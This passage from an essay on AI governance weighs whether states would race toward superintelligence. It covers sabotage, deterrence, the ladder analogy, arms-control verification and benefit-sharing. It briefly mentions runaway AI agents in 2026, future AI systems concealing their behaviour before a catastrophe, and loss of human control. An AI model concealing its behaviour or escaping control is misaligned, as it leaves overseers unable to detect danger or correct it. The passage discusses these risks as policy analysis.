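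The comparison with nuclear deterrence has limits. A missile launch is easy to detect, but AI improves in many steps, and a government might attack too late or strike the wrong building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that algorithms and chips would keep improving whatever happened to any one data centre, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it. If computer security improved enough to keep hackers out, a government could sabotage a rival's AI project only with missiles.

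Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as training a computer model. Many leaders would dismiss the danger as science fiction. They might feel differently if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A threat to attack is therefore least believable early on, when carrying it out would be safest.

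Sabotage would at least buy time for safety research and negotiation. It also fits the prize argument uncomfortably well, because each state would restrain the other for fear of the other's power, even if neither cared about humanity.

### Rewards before the last step

Many people who favour racing think a loss of control is unlikely. In the worked example, a government that puts the risk at 1 per cent expects to gain from a race even if its rival joins in, so it has no reason to want an agreement. Expert opinion cannot settle how high the risk is. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest did not.

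Two governments may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 1 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, the first will race and the second will hold back. The least cautious actor therefore decides for everyone, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse".

Others accept the danger but expect engineers to overcome it. They say that researchers learn how to control powerful AI by working with it, and that AI systems can do much of this research themselves. Slowing down, they argue, would therefore delay the solution as well as the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Many safety methods also work by showing developers that a system is dangerous, which helps only if they can stop.

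The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports Aschenbrenner's plan to gain a comfortable lead and then slow down, because a state that is far ahead gives up less by pausing. But the plan works only if the lead survives theft and sabotage. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, pointing out that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about alignment.

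Yudkowsky and Soares think control is very unlikely to succeed, but their analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why people might keep going. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung except the top one brings five times as much money as the one before. The top rung explodes and kills everybody, and nobody knows how many rungs there are.

Suppose each new rung multiplies a climber's money by five but has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. A climber who thinks only about money should take the next rung, because its expected value is 4.5 times what the climber already has. After ten rungs, the chance that everyone is dead is about 65 per cent. Stopping alone does not help much if another climber carries on.

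This weakens the claim that there is no prize. Superintelligence would be worthless to the winner, but less advanced AI already earns money, finds flaws in software and helps armies choose targets. A government can gain these benefits without building superintelligence, and each success makes the next step toward it look safer. Rendall compares this series of steps to nuclear deterrence, which tempts each new leader in the same way.

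The analogy is also weak because there may be some warning before the top rung, like the accidents with runaway agents in 2026. It is uncertain whether later warnings would come in time, because a more capable system might be better at concealing its behaviour.

### Keeping the lower rungs

If less capable AI systems provide most of the value, states could agree not to build the most capable ones and still keep most of the benefits. Those benefits would then be largely separable from the danger, just as companies could make refrigerators without damaging the ozone layer once they had substitutes for CFCs.

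Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible. They draw on arms control research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that agreements work best when inspectors can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and when the technology is not yet integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Otherwise inspectors have to look at so much that they learn other secrets. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both, because it would need enormous, visible data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

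That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Companies sell their most advanced general-purpose models to the public and use the income to train the next ones, so a bigger training run may be both an ordinary business investment and a step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman recognised that smaller or more widely distributed training runs would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

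Inspectors could look at what a data centre is doing instead of how large it is. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people, as a destabilising project and leave everyday services alone. They suggest that an AI inspector could read the code on site and report only whether the owner was complying. No such inspector exists yet, and each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

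If a state gets new medicines and productive factories from narrower AI whether or not it races, those benefits make restraint less painful but don't change the temptation to race. To reduce that temptation, permitted AI would have to make superintelligence less of an advantage, for example by protecting networks and nuclear forces against it. Rendall and colleagues mention proposals to favour technologies that help defenders, but say researchers still need to find out whether AI can be steered in this way.

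The strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose has a similar effect. They want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's advances, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the worked example, if good defences cut the harm of losing from 6 to 1, a state whose rival is racing would hold back once the risk passed 10 per cent, instead of 14.5 per cent. But it would still be tempted to race alone at any risk up to 18 per cent, because the defences would not change the value of winning.

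Sharing the benefits would weaken both motives for racing by making winning less valuable and losing less costly. If the winner had to hand over part of its gains, so that winning was worth 6 and losing cost only 2, racing would stop being the best reply to a racing rival at about 7.5 per cent. Above about 11 per cent, holding back would always be better. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which would combine benefit-sharing with domestic safety rules and limits on chip sales to countries that do not join. Critics of such clubs warn that they could divide the world into countries with advanced AI and countries without it, a kind of division that many governments already resent in the nuclear order.

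States can share safety techniques too, since no state wants a rival to lose control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. More complex safety technology was harder to share because explaining it could reveal secrets about the weapons.

Under an international monopoly, all countries would build advanced AI together, as the Acheson-Lilienthal board proposed for atomic energy. This would remove the contest between members, but they would still have to agree on who controlled the system.

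Countries can easily share money and medicines, but not military superiority, because it consists of being stronger than somebody else. A promise to share would also be hardest to enforce just after a country had gained a decisive advantage, which is when the promise would matter most. That country could stop sharing, and no other country could make it continue.
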